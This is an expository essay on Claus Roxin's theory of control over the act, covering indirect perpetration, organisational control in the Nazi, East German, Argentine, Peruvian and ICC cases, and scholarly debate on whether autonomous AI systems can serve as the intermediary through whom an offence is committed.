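# Roxin's theory of control over the act and offences committed through autonomous systems

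## What makes someone a perpetrator: Roxin's theory of control

Claus Roxin (1931–2025) was a German criminal lawyer whose best-known theory concerns who counts as the perpetrator of an offence when several people are involved. He held that, for most offences, the perpetrator is whoever has control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*). This person is the central figure, who decides whether and how the offence happens, even if someone else carries it out. In the usual first example, a doctor hands a nurse a syringe of lethal poison, tells her that it contains a harmless painkiller and instructs her to inject a patient. She does so, and the patient dies.

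The nurse gave the injection, but she did not know it would kill the patient, so no court can convict her of intentional homicide. The doctor never touched the patient. *Grundfälle zur mittelbaren Täterschaft, § 25 I Alt. 2 StGB* (Koch, 2008), a review of the standard cases for law students, sets out the accepted German view that the doctor is guilty of the killing as an indirect perpetrator, someone who commits an offence through another person. The doctor is the "person behind" and the nurse is the intermediary. Few people would dispute that result, but it is harder to explain why it is right, and how far the same reasoning applies if the nurse knows what is in the syringe.

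### Why the label matters

German criminal law distinguishes perpetrators from accessories where the offence is intentional. A perpetrator commits their own offence, while an accessory takes part in someone else's, by instigating it (section 26 of the German Criminal Code) or assisting it (section 27). An instigator faces the same range of punishment as the perpetrator, and someone who assists faces a lower one. A legal system does not need this distinction. Austrian criminal law treats everyone who contributes to an offence as a perpetrator, and so does the German law of regulatory offences.

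Gründel (2026), in *Die mittelbare Täterschaft als Zurechnungsbegrenzung*, describes two readings of this scheme. On the wide reading, anyone who causes the prohibited result is a perpetrator, and the sections on accessories only soften the consequences for some of them. On the narrow reading, a perpetrator is someone whose conduct fits the statutory description of the offence, and the sections on accessories extend punishment to people whose conduct does not. Gründel prefers the narrow reading for intentional offences but finds several of the usual arguments for it weaker than commonly thought. One argument he accepts is that section 26 expressly gives the instigator a perpetrator's punishment, which would be an odd provision if the instigator were already a perpetrator.

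Under Section 25, a person is a perpetrator if they commit an offence themselves, through another, or jointly with others. Koch notes that the legislature deliberately left open when someone acts "through another", so courts and scholars had to work out a test.

### The tests Roxin opposed

When Roxin published his monograph *Täterschaft und Tatherrschaft* ("Perpetration and control over the act") in 1963, two older tests were available. Under the formal test, the perpetrator is whoever performs at least part of the act that the statute prohibits. This works well enough for a robbery in which one man uses violence and the other takes the goods, but badly for the syringe case, because only the nurse performs the prohibited act.

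Under the subjective test, a person is a perpetrator if they want the act as their own and an accessory if they want it as somebody else's. In 1962 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, applied this test to Bogdan Staschinskij, a Soviet agent who had killed two exiled politicians in Munich on the orders of his secret service. It convicted him only as an accessory because, according to Roxin's *Las formas de intervención en el delito*, a later survey of the German debate, it found that he had lacked the will of a perpetrator. Courts reasoned in the same way about men who had killed with their own hands for the Nazi state, and generally convicted them as accessories too. If the killers are accessories because they only wanted to help, and their superiors can plead the same, the gravest crimes may have hardly any perpetrators.

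The present wording of section 25 dates from 1975. Roxin thought it ruled out such judgments because someone who personally carries out every element of an offence can hardly fail to have committed it "oneself". In a decision reported in 1997, however, the court left open the possibility of extreme exceptions, though none had come before it when Roxin wrote.

### Three kinds of control

The idea of control predates Roxin. Gründel traces it to Adolf Lobe, who required that the perpetrator's will actually govern and steer the execution, and then to Hans Welzel, who held that the perpetrator shapes the act by planned steering. According to *Das Strafrecht nach Claus Roxin* (Greco 2025), an obituary by a former doctoral student, the idea was little more than a slogan until Roxin built a system on it. The system has one kind of control for each form of perpetration in the Code.

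Direct perpetration is based on control over one's own action. Anyone who intentionally carries out the offence with their own hands has this control, regardless of who gave the order or whose interest the act served. On this view, Staschinskij was plainly a perpetrator.

Co-perpetration rests on control over a shared plan, which Roxin called functional control. If one man holds the victim while another stabs, the first inflicts no wound, but the plan fails if either he lets go or the other man drops the knife. Each controls the whole through an essential contribution. Roxin also required the contribution to be made while the offence is under way, a restriction that most of his colleagues did not accept. On his view, someone who only prepares the offence gives up control when others take over, even if the preparation was indispensable. The courts apply the label much more broadly. In one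 case, two wanted men had agreed to shoot their way out if the police ever stopped them. When the police did, one man killed two officers and tried to kill two more, while the other threw away his pistol and put up his hands. The Federal Court of Justice convicted the second man as co-perpetrator of both killings and both attempts. Roxin rejected the decision, and on his theory it is difficult to see how the second man controlled the shootings after he had surrendered.

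Indirect perpetration rests on control over another person's will. The doctor has this kind of control. It is the hardest kind to define, because the person who exercises it neither performs the act nor shares in performing it.

### Control by error and by coercion

In cases of error, the person behind has a plan that exploits the intermediary's lack of knowledge. The doctor can use the nurse to give the poison because she does not know about it. Koch sorts these gaps in knowledge by the stage of the legal analysis at which they appear. The nurse lacks intent. A police officer deceived into arresting an innocent man acts intentionally, but may be acting lawfully on the evidence before him. A father who beats his child because a professor of criminal law has assured him that parents may do so acts intentionally and unlawfully, but without culpability (personal blame) if he could not have known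 that the advice was wrong.

The intermediary can even be the victim. In the "Sirius" case of 1983, a man persuaded a credulous woman that he came from the star Sirius and that, once she left her body, she would wake in a new one beside Lake Geneva. He told her to insure her life in his favour first. She dropped a switched-on hairdryer into her bath and survived only because of a defect. The Federal Court of Justice held the man guilty of attempted murder, committed through the woman herself.

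However, not every lie gives the liar control. Koch gives the example of a doctor who falsely tells his lover's husband that the husband is dying of cancer, expecting him to kill himself. The husband does so, knowing that he is ending his life and mistaken only about his reason for doing it. Koch concludes that the doctor does not control the death and goes unpunished for it, though Koch is visibly uneasy with this result. Other scholars would convict the doctor because they consider a suicide brought about by such a deception involuntary.

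In coercion cases, the intermediary knows what he is doing but lacks a free choice. A man forced at gunpoint to throw a stone through a neighbour's window understands that he is breaking it and that he has no right to. The person behind him makes the decision and applies enough pressure to impose it. Most German scholars determine how much pressure is enough by section 35 of the Code, which excuses a person who acts to avert a present danger to life, limb or liberty. If a man threatens to leave his lover unless she kills her husband, and she does it, section 35 does not excuse her, so she is the perpetrator and he is an instigator. A minority would count any unlawful threat, because the person making it dominates the other in fact, whether or not the law expects the other to resist. Koch sides with the majority, mainly because courts can apply the statutory line.

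### Offences that do not depend on control

Roxin exempted some offences from the control test. In what he called offences of duty, the perpetrator is whoever breaches a special duty, however small their part in events. Günther Jakobs, in *El ocaso del dominio del hecho* ("The twilight of control over the act"), gives the example of parents who manage their child's money. They are perpetrators whether they take the money themselves, encourage a friend to take it, or watch the friend take it and do nothing. Late in life Roxin largely gave up the idea that breaching a duty from outside criminal law is what makes someone a perpetrator of these offences. Greco recounts that he moved towards the view of his pupil Bernd Schünemann that a deeper form of control underlies such duties as well.

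There are also offences that a person can commit only with their own hands. Perverting the course of justice is one of them. Someone who forces a judge to give a false judgment by threatening to kill them has full control, but is an instigator rather than a perpetrator because the judge gives the judgment.

### When the intermediary is guilty too

In the standard cases, error or coercion relieves the intermediary of full responsibility. Many scholars have generalised this into the responsibility principle, which holds that nobody commits an offence *through* a person who is fully responsible for it. That person is a perpetrator, and whoever prompted them to act is an accessory. Welzel thought that a perpetrator behind another perpetrator was not a valid concept.

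The rule fits the way the Code treats accessories. An accessory's guilt derives from somebody else's offence, so section 26 requires a principal who acts intentionally and unlawfully, though not necessarily culpably. The doctor cannot have instigated the nurse, because she committed no intentional offence. If he were not an indirect perpetrator, his intention to kill would go unpunished. The man at gunpoint meets the requirement because he broke the window intentionally and unlawfully, though he is free of blame. The gunman could therefore be an instigator or an indirect perpetrator, depending on whether he controlled the act.

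Some cases fall between assistance and indirect perpetration. Gründel discusses a pharmacist whose customer asks for "the necessary" for a sick friend, meaning the friend's usual medicine. The pharmacist has heard that the two have quarrelled, assumes that the customer wants poison, approves, and hands over a poison that looks just like the medicine. The unsuspecting customer gives it to his friend, who dies. The pharmacist cannot be an assistant, because the customer did not intend to kill. Nor can he be an indirect perpetrator, because he does not realise that the customer is unaware of the poison. He has only attempted to assist, which German law does not punish, so he escapes liability for an intentional killing, though he may be liable for negligent homicide.

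Roxin accepted the responsibility principle but allowed exceptions, and in 1988 the Federal Court of Justice agreed that exceptions were possible. Two people had convinced a suggestible police officer that a demonic "Cat King" would destroy millions unless he sacrificed a particular woman. He stabbed her, but she survived. He could have avoided his mistaken belief that he was permitted to kill, so he was guilty of attempted homicide. The court still convicted the two people who had deceived him as indirect perpetrators, because they had created his delusion and used it to steer him. It added that the outcome in other cases depends on the kind of error and the intensity of the influence. Koch agrees with the judgment but resists extending it. Suppose A tells B that a Kandinsky is a worthless daub and gets him to destroy it. Roxin would call A an indirect perpetrator, since only A grasps the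 scale of the damage. Koch objects that B knows he is destroying another person's property and decides to do it, which leaves little for A to control. Roxin's most famous exception, control through orders within an organisation whose members are replaceable, requires no error.

### Jakobs's objection

Jakobs thinks that the word "control" obscures the prior, normative question of who is responsible for a course of events. Control only measures the size of each participant's share. He starts with the person who acts last, whose control looks most like a plain fact. A worker at a chemical plant has to empty a tank into a river when set conditions are met. They are met, but he has overheard two engineers and knows that the tank holds illegal waste. He opens the valve. For Jakobs, the engineers commit the pollution offence and the worker does not, because the quality of the liquid is their responsibility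 and his knowledge is accidental.

Jakobs treats indirect perpetration in the same way. He writes that it makes no difference whether someone sets a dog or a drunk on a victim, because both are forces of nature that the person behind the attack uses. One can ask only of the drunk whether his condition was his own affair, and examining who steered whom cannot answer that question. Jakobs also raises the case of a seller who, to help his business, declares a product harmless while accepting that it may not be. The seller does not know who will use it or how, and he is responsible for the harm even though he controls very little.

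This is partly right. The limit in section 35 is a legal line drawn across a continuum of pressure, and the rule that nobody under fourteen is criminally responsible is also a legal line. But Roxin never presented control as a bare fact. Greco describes his method as combining evaluation with reality, so that the law determines what matters and the structure of actual events determines who has it. Greco also suspects that writers who claim to do without control are tacitly relying on it, since they have no better basis for section 25.

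A stronger reply is that responsibility in Jakobs's sense cannot by itself separate accessories from perpetrators. It is close to what German lawyers call objective attribution, the test of whether a result realises an impermissible risk that the accused created, and Greco points out that an accessory creates such a risk too. Jakobs does not deny this. He falls back on degrees of control to distinguish the two and says that only the sentence depends on the distinction. That is hard to reconcile with the Code, under which the category can decide whether there is any punishment. In September 2023 the Federal Court of Justice dealt with a man who had urged his eleven-year-old nephew to stab his mother in her sleep, leaving the time and details to the boy. The boy only pretended to agree. Eisele (2024), in *Strafrecht AT*, explains that the uncle would have gone unpunished as an indirect perpetrator,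 because his attempt had not yet begun, whereas attempted instigation to murder is punishable.

The court decided the case on whether the uncle in fact controlled the events, not on the boy's age alone, and found that he did not. This seems to support the factual view, although Eisele wonders whether the court was partly motivated by a wish to avoid an acquittal. Many scholars still hold that anyone who uses a child is an indirect perpetrator, whatever the child understands.

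The two views differ mainly over the subordinate who knows that his act will cause harm. Roxin considered a waiter who serves a meal that he knows the cook has poisoned. Wolfgang Schild had suggested that the waiter's servant role makes him a mere accessory. Roxin answered that the waiter controls whether a guest dies, and that killing guests is no part of a waiter's role. That seems right. If it is, Jakobs needs a reason to treat the man at the valve differently, and the argument that it was not his job to know seems much weaker when he does know.

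## Control through an organisation, and what the courts made of it

Roxin asked how criminal law should classify a man like Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps and had just stood trial in Jerusalem. Eichmann gave orders far from the killing. The men who carried it out knew what they were doing and, as a rule, acted under no threat that would have excused them, so they were guilty of murder themselves. Under the responsibility principle, Eichmann would then be only an instigator, in the same category as someone who persuades a friend to commit a burglary.

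The German courts of the time offered little alternative. *Claus Roxins Aufsatz „Straftaten im Rahmen organisatorischer Machtapparate“ aus dem Jahr 1963* (Czisnik, 2021) describes a 1958 trial in Ulm in which prosecutors charged members of a mobile killing squad as co-perpetrators, but the court convicted them only of assisting. In nearly every such judgment, the courts named Hitler, Himmler, Heydrich and others at the top as mainly responsible. By 1963 the criminal lawyer Jürgen Baumann was complaining that the Nazi crimes had one perpetrator and sixty million accessories.

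At Nuremberg the American prosecutor Robert Jackson asked the tribunal to declare organisations such as the SS and the Reich cabinet criminal. He relied on conspiracy, an Anglo-American concept that makes people answerable for what their group does. The tribunal refused in the case of the cabinet, because nobody had shown that the ministers acted as a group after 1937, when they no longer held cabinet meetings. Czisnik points out that the lack of meetings reflected how the regime worked, since orders came from a remote leader and nobody needed to confer. A theory that requires people to act together therefore does not cover a system in which they only obey orders.

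In an article published in 1963, Roxin proposed a further kind of control over another's will, beside error and coercion. The *Juristenzeitung*, a leading law journal, had turned the article down, the only such rejection of his career. He argued that someone who can give orders within an apparatus of power does not need to deceive or threaten the person who carries them out, because if one man refuses, another takes his place and the killing goes ahead. Roxin later called this organisational control (*Organisationsherrschaft*). Eichmann had it even though he took orders himself, because he also gave them. His lawyer argued that the murders would have happened without him. Roxin rejected this defence because a person who commits an offence is responsible for it even if somebody else would otherwise have committed it. The replaceability of subordinates therefore helps to establish the superior's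 control but does not excuse the subordinates.

### Why not instigation or co-perpetration?

Some German scholars, including Jakobs, have treated the leader and the executor as co-perpetrators. In his 2006 Seville lecture, *El dominio de organización como forma independiente de autoría mediata*, Roxin replied that giving an order and obeying it do not amount to a joint decision. He added that the two do not divide the work between them either, since the leader takes no part in carrying out the offence and usually does not know the executor.

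Roxin disagreed with scholars who see the leader as an instigator. He accepted that both prompt someone else to act, but argued that an instigator leaves that person to decide whether the offence happens. In a criminal apparatus the leader has already made that decision, and the executor, who is often at the scene only by chance, can at most change the details.

Both proposals assume that a man who freely decides to kill cannot be anyone's tool. Roxin thought the tool was the apparatus, with its many members and their different functions, and that the man who fires the shot was one part of it. That man controls his own act, but this does not prevent the leader from controlling the organisation. The leader's control comes from the leader's own position and does not require a defect in the executor, such as the nurse's ignorance in the syringe case. That position can make the result more certain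 than a lie or a threat would, because a camp carries on even if a guard sees through the propaganda, whereas the doctor's plan fails if the nurse sees through the lie.

### The four conditions

The argument therefore depends on why an order in such an apparatus is so likely to succeed. Roxin gave three reasons in his 1963 article and had added a fourth by 2006.

To be an indirect perpetrator, the person behind the offences must have the power to command within a tightly led organisation and must use it to bring them about. This requirement connects a particular person to the working of the organisation. A camp commandant who orders killings has this power even if he is passing on instructions from above, so a chain of command can contain several indirect perpetrators. Camp staff who neither order killings nor help to carry them out are at most guilty of assistance, and only if they knowingly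 furthered the crimes.

The apparatus must also have detached itself from the law. Some of Roxin's supporters, notably Kai Ambos and Francisco Muñoz Conde, doubt this condition. Roxin defended it by narrowing it. The state need only have detached itself from the law in relation to the offences in question, and the test is how the law judges those acts today, whatever the regime thought of them. He used the guards at the Berlin Wall to explain why detachment makes it more certain that orders will be carried out. If East Germany had generally forbidden the guards to shoot fugitives, and a few officials had ordered it without authority, any guard could have refused by pointing to the law. A guard cannot refuse on that ground when the apparatus has detached itself from the law.

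Fungibility means that those who carry out orders can be replaced, so a single refusal does not save the victim. Joachim Renzikowski objected that people who might have stepped in, but did not, cannot give anyone control over the man who acted. His objection would hold if the leader's tool were that one man, but if the tool is the organisation, others willing to carry out the order are already in its ranks and so are not hypothetical.

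Friedrich-Christian Schroeder raised the more awkward case of a specialist whom nobody can replace. Roxin conceded that his theory does not cover it. A secret service that must recruit the one person able to do a job is doing only what a private individual could do, and whoever hires him is an instigator unless the pressure amounts to coercion. The same applies to a criminal gang that orders forged passports from an outside workshop. The concession is consistent with Roxin's theory, but it complicates one of his own examples. In 1963 he had argued that, without his theory, the head of the secret service that sent the assassin Staschinskij would be among those who wrongly escaped liability as perpetrators. Given the concession, whether the theory covers him depends on how many other agents the service could have sent.

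Another objection is that a guard at the Wall could have missed on purpose. Roxin answered that a regime bent on stopping escapes has to make its guards watch one another, as East Germany did, and that an escape through sabotage was a breakdown in the system. But he admitted that replacing an executor was easier in the camps than at the Wall, where much depended on a few soldiers at one moment. He added the fourth condition, the executors' considerably heightened readiness to act, partly for this reason.

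This readiness comes from belonging to the organisation. New members adapt to what others expect of them. Some are ambitious or fanatical, and some are sadists who believe they can indulge themselves without punishment. Others dislike the work but fear for their jobs or tell themselves that someone else would do it anyway. None of this excuses them, and some of it makes their guilt worse. Somebody will probably carry out the order because members are fungible, and their readiness makes it likely that the first person to receive it will. But readiness alone gives nobody control, because a person eager to commit an offence is still free. Roxin counted it only as part of how a criminal organisation works.

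### The Argentine commanders

A court in Buenos Aires adopted the theory nine years before Germany's highest criminal court did. On 9 December 1985 the Federal Chamber convicted five of nine former military commanders for crimes that followed the coup of March 1976. Their forces had abducted, secretly detained and tortured people suspected of subversion, many of whom never returned. None of the commanders had personally carried out these acts.

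The relevant chapter of the judgment, reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *De la participación* (1985), follows Roxin closely. The court described the system itself as the instrument and the executor as a cog in a huge machine. If he refused, another would automatically replace him, so the commanders controlled an "undetermined will" rather than the will of any particular man. It therefore did not matter whether a given subordinate was guilty or could plead obedience to orders. The court also relied on article 514 of the Code of Military Justice, which made a superior solely responsible for an offence resulting from a service order. It thought co-perpetration was also arguable but saw no practical difference.

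On 30 December 1986 Argentina's Supreme Court, the Corte Suprema de Justicia de la Nación, rejected the theory on appeal in *Causa originariamente instruida por el Consejo Supremo de las Fuerzas Armadas* (1986). It reclassified the commanders as necessary cooperators, a class of accessory whom Argentine law punishes like perpetrators. It read article 514 as a rule about military discipline that did not extend to the torture and killing of civilians in peacetime. Under the ordinary Criminal Code, it held, a perpetrator is someone who takes part in the execution, and convicting anyone else as a perpetrator breaches the constitutional rule that punishment requires a prior law. It gave the example of a man who pays for a murder, whom the code does not treat as a perpetrator however decisive his money was.

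That argument has less force in Germany, where the code expressly recognises commission "through another". The second argument is harder to avoid, because the Federal Chamber, as the trial court, had itself found that the lower ranks had wide freedom to decide whether a prisoner went free, faced a court or died. The Supreme Court thought this freedom incompatible with the degree of subjection that Roxin's theory assumes. The best answer is the Chamber's point that the commanders could end the whole system whenever they chose. When they announced that the war was over, the abductions stopped. This shows that they controlled whether the killing went on, but it is weaker evidence that they controlled the death of any one prisoner.

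### The killings at the East German border

The German case concerned seven people killed while trying to leave East Germany between 1971 and 1989, five by mines and two by gunfire. The Federal Constitutional Court (1996) names the defendants as Albrecht, Keßler and Streletz. They had belonged to the National Defence Council, whose decisions were the basis for the border troops' orders. The Berlin Regional Court convicted Keßler and Streletz of instigating homicide and Albrecht only of assisting. It refused to apply organisational control, partly because it did not consider East Germany a totalitarian state comparable to Hitler's, and partly because the soldier at the border made the final decision to shoot.

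In its judgment of 26 July 1994, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH 1994) held all three to be indirect perpetrators. It accepted the responsibility principle as the normal rule, but found that in some cases the contribution of the person behind the executor leads almost automatically to the offence. This can happen when he uses an organisation's structures and his contribution sets off "regular processes" within them. If he knows this, exploits the executor's unconditional readiness to commit the offence and wants the result as the outcome of his own conduct, he is an indirect perpetrator.

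The new classification did not change Keßler's and Streletz's sentences, but Albrecht's overall sentence rose from four and a half years to five years and one month. The Federal Constitutional Court unanimously rejected the three men's complaints in October 1996. By then, the Federal Court of Justice had applied its ruling to another border killing in BGH (1996). In BGH (1999), it upheld the convictions of three members of the party's Politburo, including Egon Krenz, who had briefly led the country in late 1989.

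The facts set out in the 1999 judgment fit Roxin's conditions rather well, because the army replaced reluctant guards and made the rest readier to fire. If guards were unwilling to shoot, the army took them off border duty, and if doubts about them persisted, it moved them to desk work or another unit. Guards who stopped an escape received medals, money, extra leave or promotion. If someone got through, the responsible commanders regularly faced disciplinary proceedings.

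The BGH's formula, however, is much looser than the facts required. It does not mention fungibility or require detachment from the law. Nor does it require a power to command, since the court said the same reasoning could cover an outsider who deliberately uses an unlawful state apparatus for his own ends, such as an informer whose report leads to an unlawful death sentence. The court also said that the problem of responsibility in business enterprises "can be solved in this way", and it later decided a series of cases on that basis.

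Roxin rejected extending the theory to businesses because he thought an ordinary company usually fails to meet at least three of his four conditions. It does not work outside the law unless crime was its purpose from the start. It has no reserve of staff prepared to commit offences. Its employees are also not especially ready to act, because someone who illegally dumps waste for the firm risks both prosecution and dismissal.

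Roxin still wanted to punish managers as perpetrators, but under his category of offences of duty, provided they have a duty to keep the company's conduct lawful. Section 357 of the Criminal Code already treats superiors in public office similarly. His colleagues Muñoz Conde and Schünemann preferred to call managers and employees co-perpetrators, which Roxin doubted for the reasons he had given against co-perpetration in a state apparatus. He seems right at least about the court's formula, because every competent office has regular processes, and their existence is little evidence of whether a clerk will commit a crime when the boss asks.

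### Fujimori and the case for plain instigation

In April 2009 a special chamber of Peru's Supreme Court convicted the former president Alberto Fujimori of crimes that included 25 murders. The Colina group, a military intelligence unit of about thirty men, had committed the murders in two operations, one of which killed nine students and a lecturer from La Cantuta university. The court found that the men had acted on Fujimori's orders and held that he was an indirect perpetrator through an organised apparatus of power. According to Herzberg's *Das Fujimori-Urteil* (2009), the 708-page judgment sets out Roxin's theory in great detail and adopts it whole, without criticism or new arguments.

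Rolf Herzberg, a German criminal lawyer, thinks the theory is unnecessary because a president who orders a murder plainly instigates it. The president could at most be a perpetrator as well, in which case perpetration would take precedence. To show that the two can overlap, Herzberg describes a man who gets a drunk to beat someone up. If the court cannot tell whether the drunk was sober enough to be guilty, it must still be able to convict the other man of instigation. In Peru, as in Germany, instigators and perpetrators face the same range of punishment. Herzberg dismisses the argument that only the word "perpetrator" does justice to a Hitler or a Fujimori, because he regards such judgments about which word fits as arbitrary.

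The East German case partly supports his view. Albrecht's sentence rose because the lower court had treated him as a mere assistant, and a conviction for instigation might have corrected that equally well. But the label affects more than the range of punishment. The Argentine Federal Chamber noted that, on the usual view, indirect perpetration begins when the indirect perpetrator sets the executor in motion, whereas an instigated offence begins only when the executor acts.

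Herzberg also denies that an apparatus guarantees success, because subordinates can follow their conscience, take bribes or bungle the job. The Nazi leadership had resolved to kill every Polish Jew, but about one in ten survived. His objection is a fair reply to Roxin's stronger phrases about certainty, but it does not refute the comparison Roxin draws. Many people survived because the apparatus never reached them, and fungibility implies only that one executor's refusal will seldom save a victim whom the apparatus has already captured.

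As Herzberg himself observes, perpetrators do not generally need to be certain of success. A terrorist who leaves a time bomb in a parked car is a perpetrator if it kills someone, however unlikely that was. Herzberg suspects that Roxin's followers insist on certainty to compensate for the presence of a responsible person between the leader and the death. He is probably right, but this is an objection only if nothing can compensate for that person's presence, and Herzberg allows that the words "through another" are vague enough to apply whether or not the other person is responsible.

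Herzberg's objection is stronger when he asks where an apparatus begins. The Colina group was tiny compared with the organisation that murdered the European Jews, and he could not predict whether Roxin would accept it as an apparatus at all, or whether three more members would have made a difference. Requiring the apparatus to be detached from the law does little to settle this. If it need only be detached in relation to the offence in question, every illegal order seems to meet the requirement, even a single order to destroy a document. Roxin could answer that the system must operate criminally as a whole and not just once. That would exclude the order to destroy a document, but judges would still have to decide how much crime the system must commit to qualify.

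### The International Criminal Court

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), removes one of these difficulties. Under article 25(3)(a), a person can commit a crime alone, jointly with another or through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is ...". Gerhard Werle and Boris Burghardt, in Revista Penal's *Número 28*, conclude that objections based on the responsibility principle therefore do not apply under the Statute. Article 25(3)(a) does not mention control, so it leaves open whether control over an organisation is enough.

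The International Criminal Court's first case was against Thomas Lubanga, who led a Congolese militia that recruited children under fifteen. In its decision of 29 January 2007 confirming the charges, the Pre-Trial Chamber held that control over the crime distinguishes perpetrators from accessories, and it used joint control to define co-perpetration. The case did not raise the question of control through an organisation. The court's test for joint control is close to Roxin's functional control, except that the essential contribution need not be made while the crime is being carried out. The Trial Chamber convicted Lubanga as a co-perpetrator in 2012, and the Appeals Chamber upheld the conviction and the control test in 2014.

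Organisational control entered the International Criminal Court's case law on 30 September 2008, when the Pre-Trial Chamber confirmed charges against Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo over an attack on the Congolese village of Bogoro. The chamber required a hierarchical organisation under the leader's control and almost automatic compliance with orders. Members might comply because they were replaceable (fungible), but also because of strict and violent training, for instance of abducted children. Accepting training as an alternative departs from Roxin's scheme, in which members' readiness to act supplements fungibility but does not replace it.

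The chamber also combined this form of control with co-perpetration, which the court calls indirect co-perpetration. Two leaders who share a plan, each with his own militia, could each be criminally responsible for what the other's men did. The chamber justified organisational control partly by claiming that many legal systems recognised it. Werle and Burghardt doubt that claim, and the Argentine appeal alone gives some reason to be cautious about it.

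Neither man was convicted on this basis. The Trial Chamber acquitted Ngudjolo on 18 December 2012 because the evidence did not prove that he had commanded the fighters at the time of the attack. Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert agreed with the acquittal but rejected the control theory in a separate opinion. She considered it an import from German doctrine with no basis in the Statute. Article 22 requires judges to construe the definitions of crimes strictly. The Statute refers to committing a crime through another *person*, and an organisation is not a person. She feared that the emphasis on an apparatus would weaken the requirement that a leader have personal influence over the people who do the killing. She also considered indirect co-perpetration a new form of liability that the Statute does not contain.

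In Katanga's judgment, delivered on 7 March 2014, the majority accepted that a person could commit crimes through an organisation. But it did not find it proved that his militia was an apparatus whose members obeyed orders automatically, or that he had the necessary control over it. It convicted him instead under article 25(3)(d) as an accessory who had contributed to a group's crimes, chiefly by helping to supply the group with weapons. The case suggests that a loosely organised militia may not meet even the ICC's version of the test.

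Later prosecutions succeeded. In 2019 the Trial Chamber convicted Bosco Ntaganda, a senior commander in Lubanga's militia, of some crimes as a direct perpetrator and of others as an indirect co-perpetrator. The Appeals Chamber upheld the convictions on 30 March 2021, although Judge Chile Eboe-Osuji criticised the control theory in a separate opinion. Dominic Ongwen, a commander of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, then argued that the Statute did not provide for indirect co-perpetration. On 15 December 2022 the Appeals Chamber rejected that argument and held that article 25(3)(a) covers this form of commission. Van den Wyngaert's reading is therefore not the law of the court, although the text of the Statute still supports her point about the word "person".

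## Whether an AI system can be the "other" through whom an offence is committed

Judge Van den Wyngaert's point that an organisation is not a person applies even more clearly to software. Suppose a woman tells an AI agent, a program that can browse websites, fill in forms and send messages on its own, to claim refunds from an online shop for goods she never bought. The agent files the claims and the money reaches her account. Hardly anyone doubts that she is guilty, but there is a dispute over whether she committed the offence herself, as a burglar does with a crowbar, or through the agent, as the doctor did through the nurse. This dispute is about more than classification when the system is autonomous, meaning that it selects its own steps towards a goal after a person has activated it, because the user may not have asked for an offence.

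### The comparison with an innocent agent

The Israeli criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy proposed in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) that courts could treat an AI system as an innocent agent, the common-law term for an intermediary who carries out an offence without being guilty of it. His examples are a robot programmed to burn down an empty factory at night and a household robot that attacks intruders on its owner's command. In both cases a human has the intention and the machine carries out the prohibited act. Hallevy compared using the machine to using an animal or a screwdriver, without claiming that it has a mind, and wrote that what a screwdriver does is in essence the act of the person holding it.

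A man who stabs someone with a screwdriver is a direct perpetrator, and no court would treat the screwdriver as an innocent agent. If an AI system is like a screwdriver, the model of perpetration through another is unnecessary.

In 2013, the German criminal lawyer Jan Joerden likened a robot to a child or a mentally ill person because it cannot be culpable. He argued that whoever commits an offence with a robot exploits its ignorance of the legal context. This resembles Roxin's control by error. But ignorance of the law does not distinguish a robot from a simple tool such as a screwdriver. A nurse's ignorance of what is in a syringe matters because she could have refused to inject it if she had known. Joerden's comparison therefore holds only for a machine that could do something similar.

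Supporters of the model also disagree about which machines it fits. Hallevy confined it to fairly simple ones, and thought that a system that commits an offence based on its own accumulated experience is no longer an innocent agent. Dafni Lima took almost the opposite view in 2018, arguing that the model presupposes an intermediary who could understand what is happening and act differently, so only systems far more human-like than those of the time would qualify. Joerden added in 2020 that an officer operating a truly autonomous and intelligent combat drone might not be an indirect perpetrator, because the drone would be culpable itself. These positions are hard to combine, because obedience is a reason to call a machine a tool but not a reason to liken it to a child.

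### The *actuante*

Navarro-Dolmestch (2025), in *Sobre una adecuación del derecho penal ante los conflictos*, attributes the difficulty to having to choose between criminal law's two categories: subjects, who can be guilty, and objects, which subjects use. A machine that composes its own course of action has traits of both, so he proposes a third category, the *actuante* (roughly, "that which acts"). He imagines a man holding an intelligent weapon that selects the moment to fire, and asks which of them killed the victim. He does not want to punish the weapon because he thinks applying criminal law to machines would degrade human dignity. Ramos-Zaga (2025), in *Reconstrucción dogmática del sujeto penal ante los sistemas autónomos de inteligencia artificial*, takes up the category and links it to the sociologist Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, in which things as well as people help produce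 events.

In another 2025 article, *Inteligencia artificial como «actuante» en el derecho penal*, Navarro-Dolmestch favours treating a person who uses an AI system's capabilities as an indirect perpetrator. But he accepts that current doctrine requires a human instrument, and presents extending it to machines as a matter for discussion.

Navarro-Dolmestch writes that anyone who gives a system an unlawful goal makes it a mere object, like a dog trained to attack people. The woman with the false refund claims would therefore be using an object, not an *actuante*. The category of *actuante* matters only when the goal is lawful, as with a trading program that learns to place huge orders and cancel them to buy at lower prices. If nobody intended or could have foreseen the manipulation, calling the program an *actuante* describes its part in events accurately enough but does not establish the intent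 or negligence that would make a person guilty.

### The case for treating the machine as a tool

The doctor influences the nurse's will by giving her a reason to inject the patient, and she decides to do it. Opponents of the innocent-agent model reply that an AI system has no will to dominate, and that manipulating a mechanism is different from controlling somebody's decision. They add that a machine does not act in the sense of criminal law, so there is no act of another to attribute to the person behind it. Finally, the "other" in section 25 of the German Code has to be a human being. German scholars exclude animals and even companies, which are at least legal persons.

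In *„Mittelbare Täterschaft“ durch kompromittierte Systeme*, Teichmann (2026) argues from the example of botnets, networks of hijacked computers that an attacker commands remotely. A bot carries out commands but cannot be mistaken or coerced, and the law addresses no rules to it. Someone who uses a botnet to flood a company's servers with traffic therefore commits computer sabotage directly. This remains true even if the attacker acts from a distance or later loses control. If an attacker releases code that runs on its own schedule, the attacker's act is starting the process. Responsibility for what follows depends on intent and objective attribution.

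Teichmann also worries that if the ability to steer something were enough for perpetration "through another" under section 25, every use of a tool would qualify, leaving little for the section's provision on direct perpetration to cover. Someone who only wrote the malware might then count as an indirect perpetrator of attacks that other people carried out with it.

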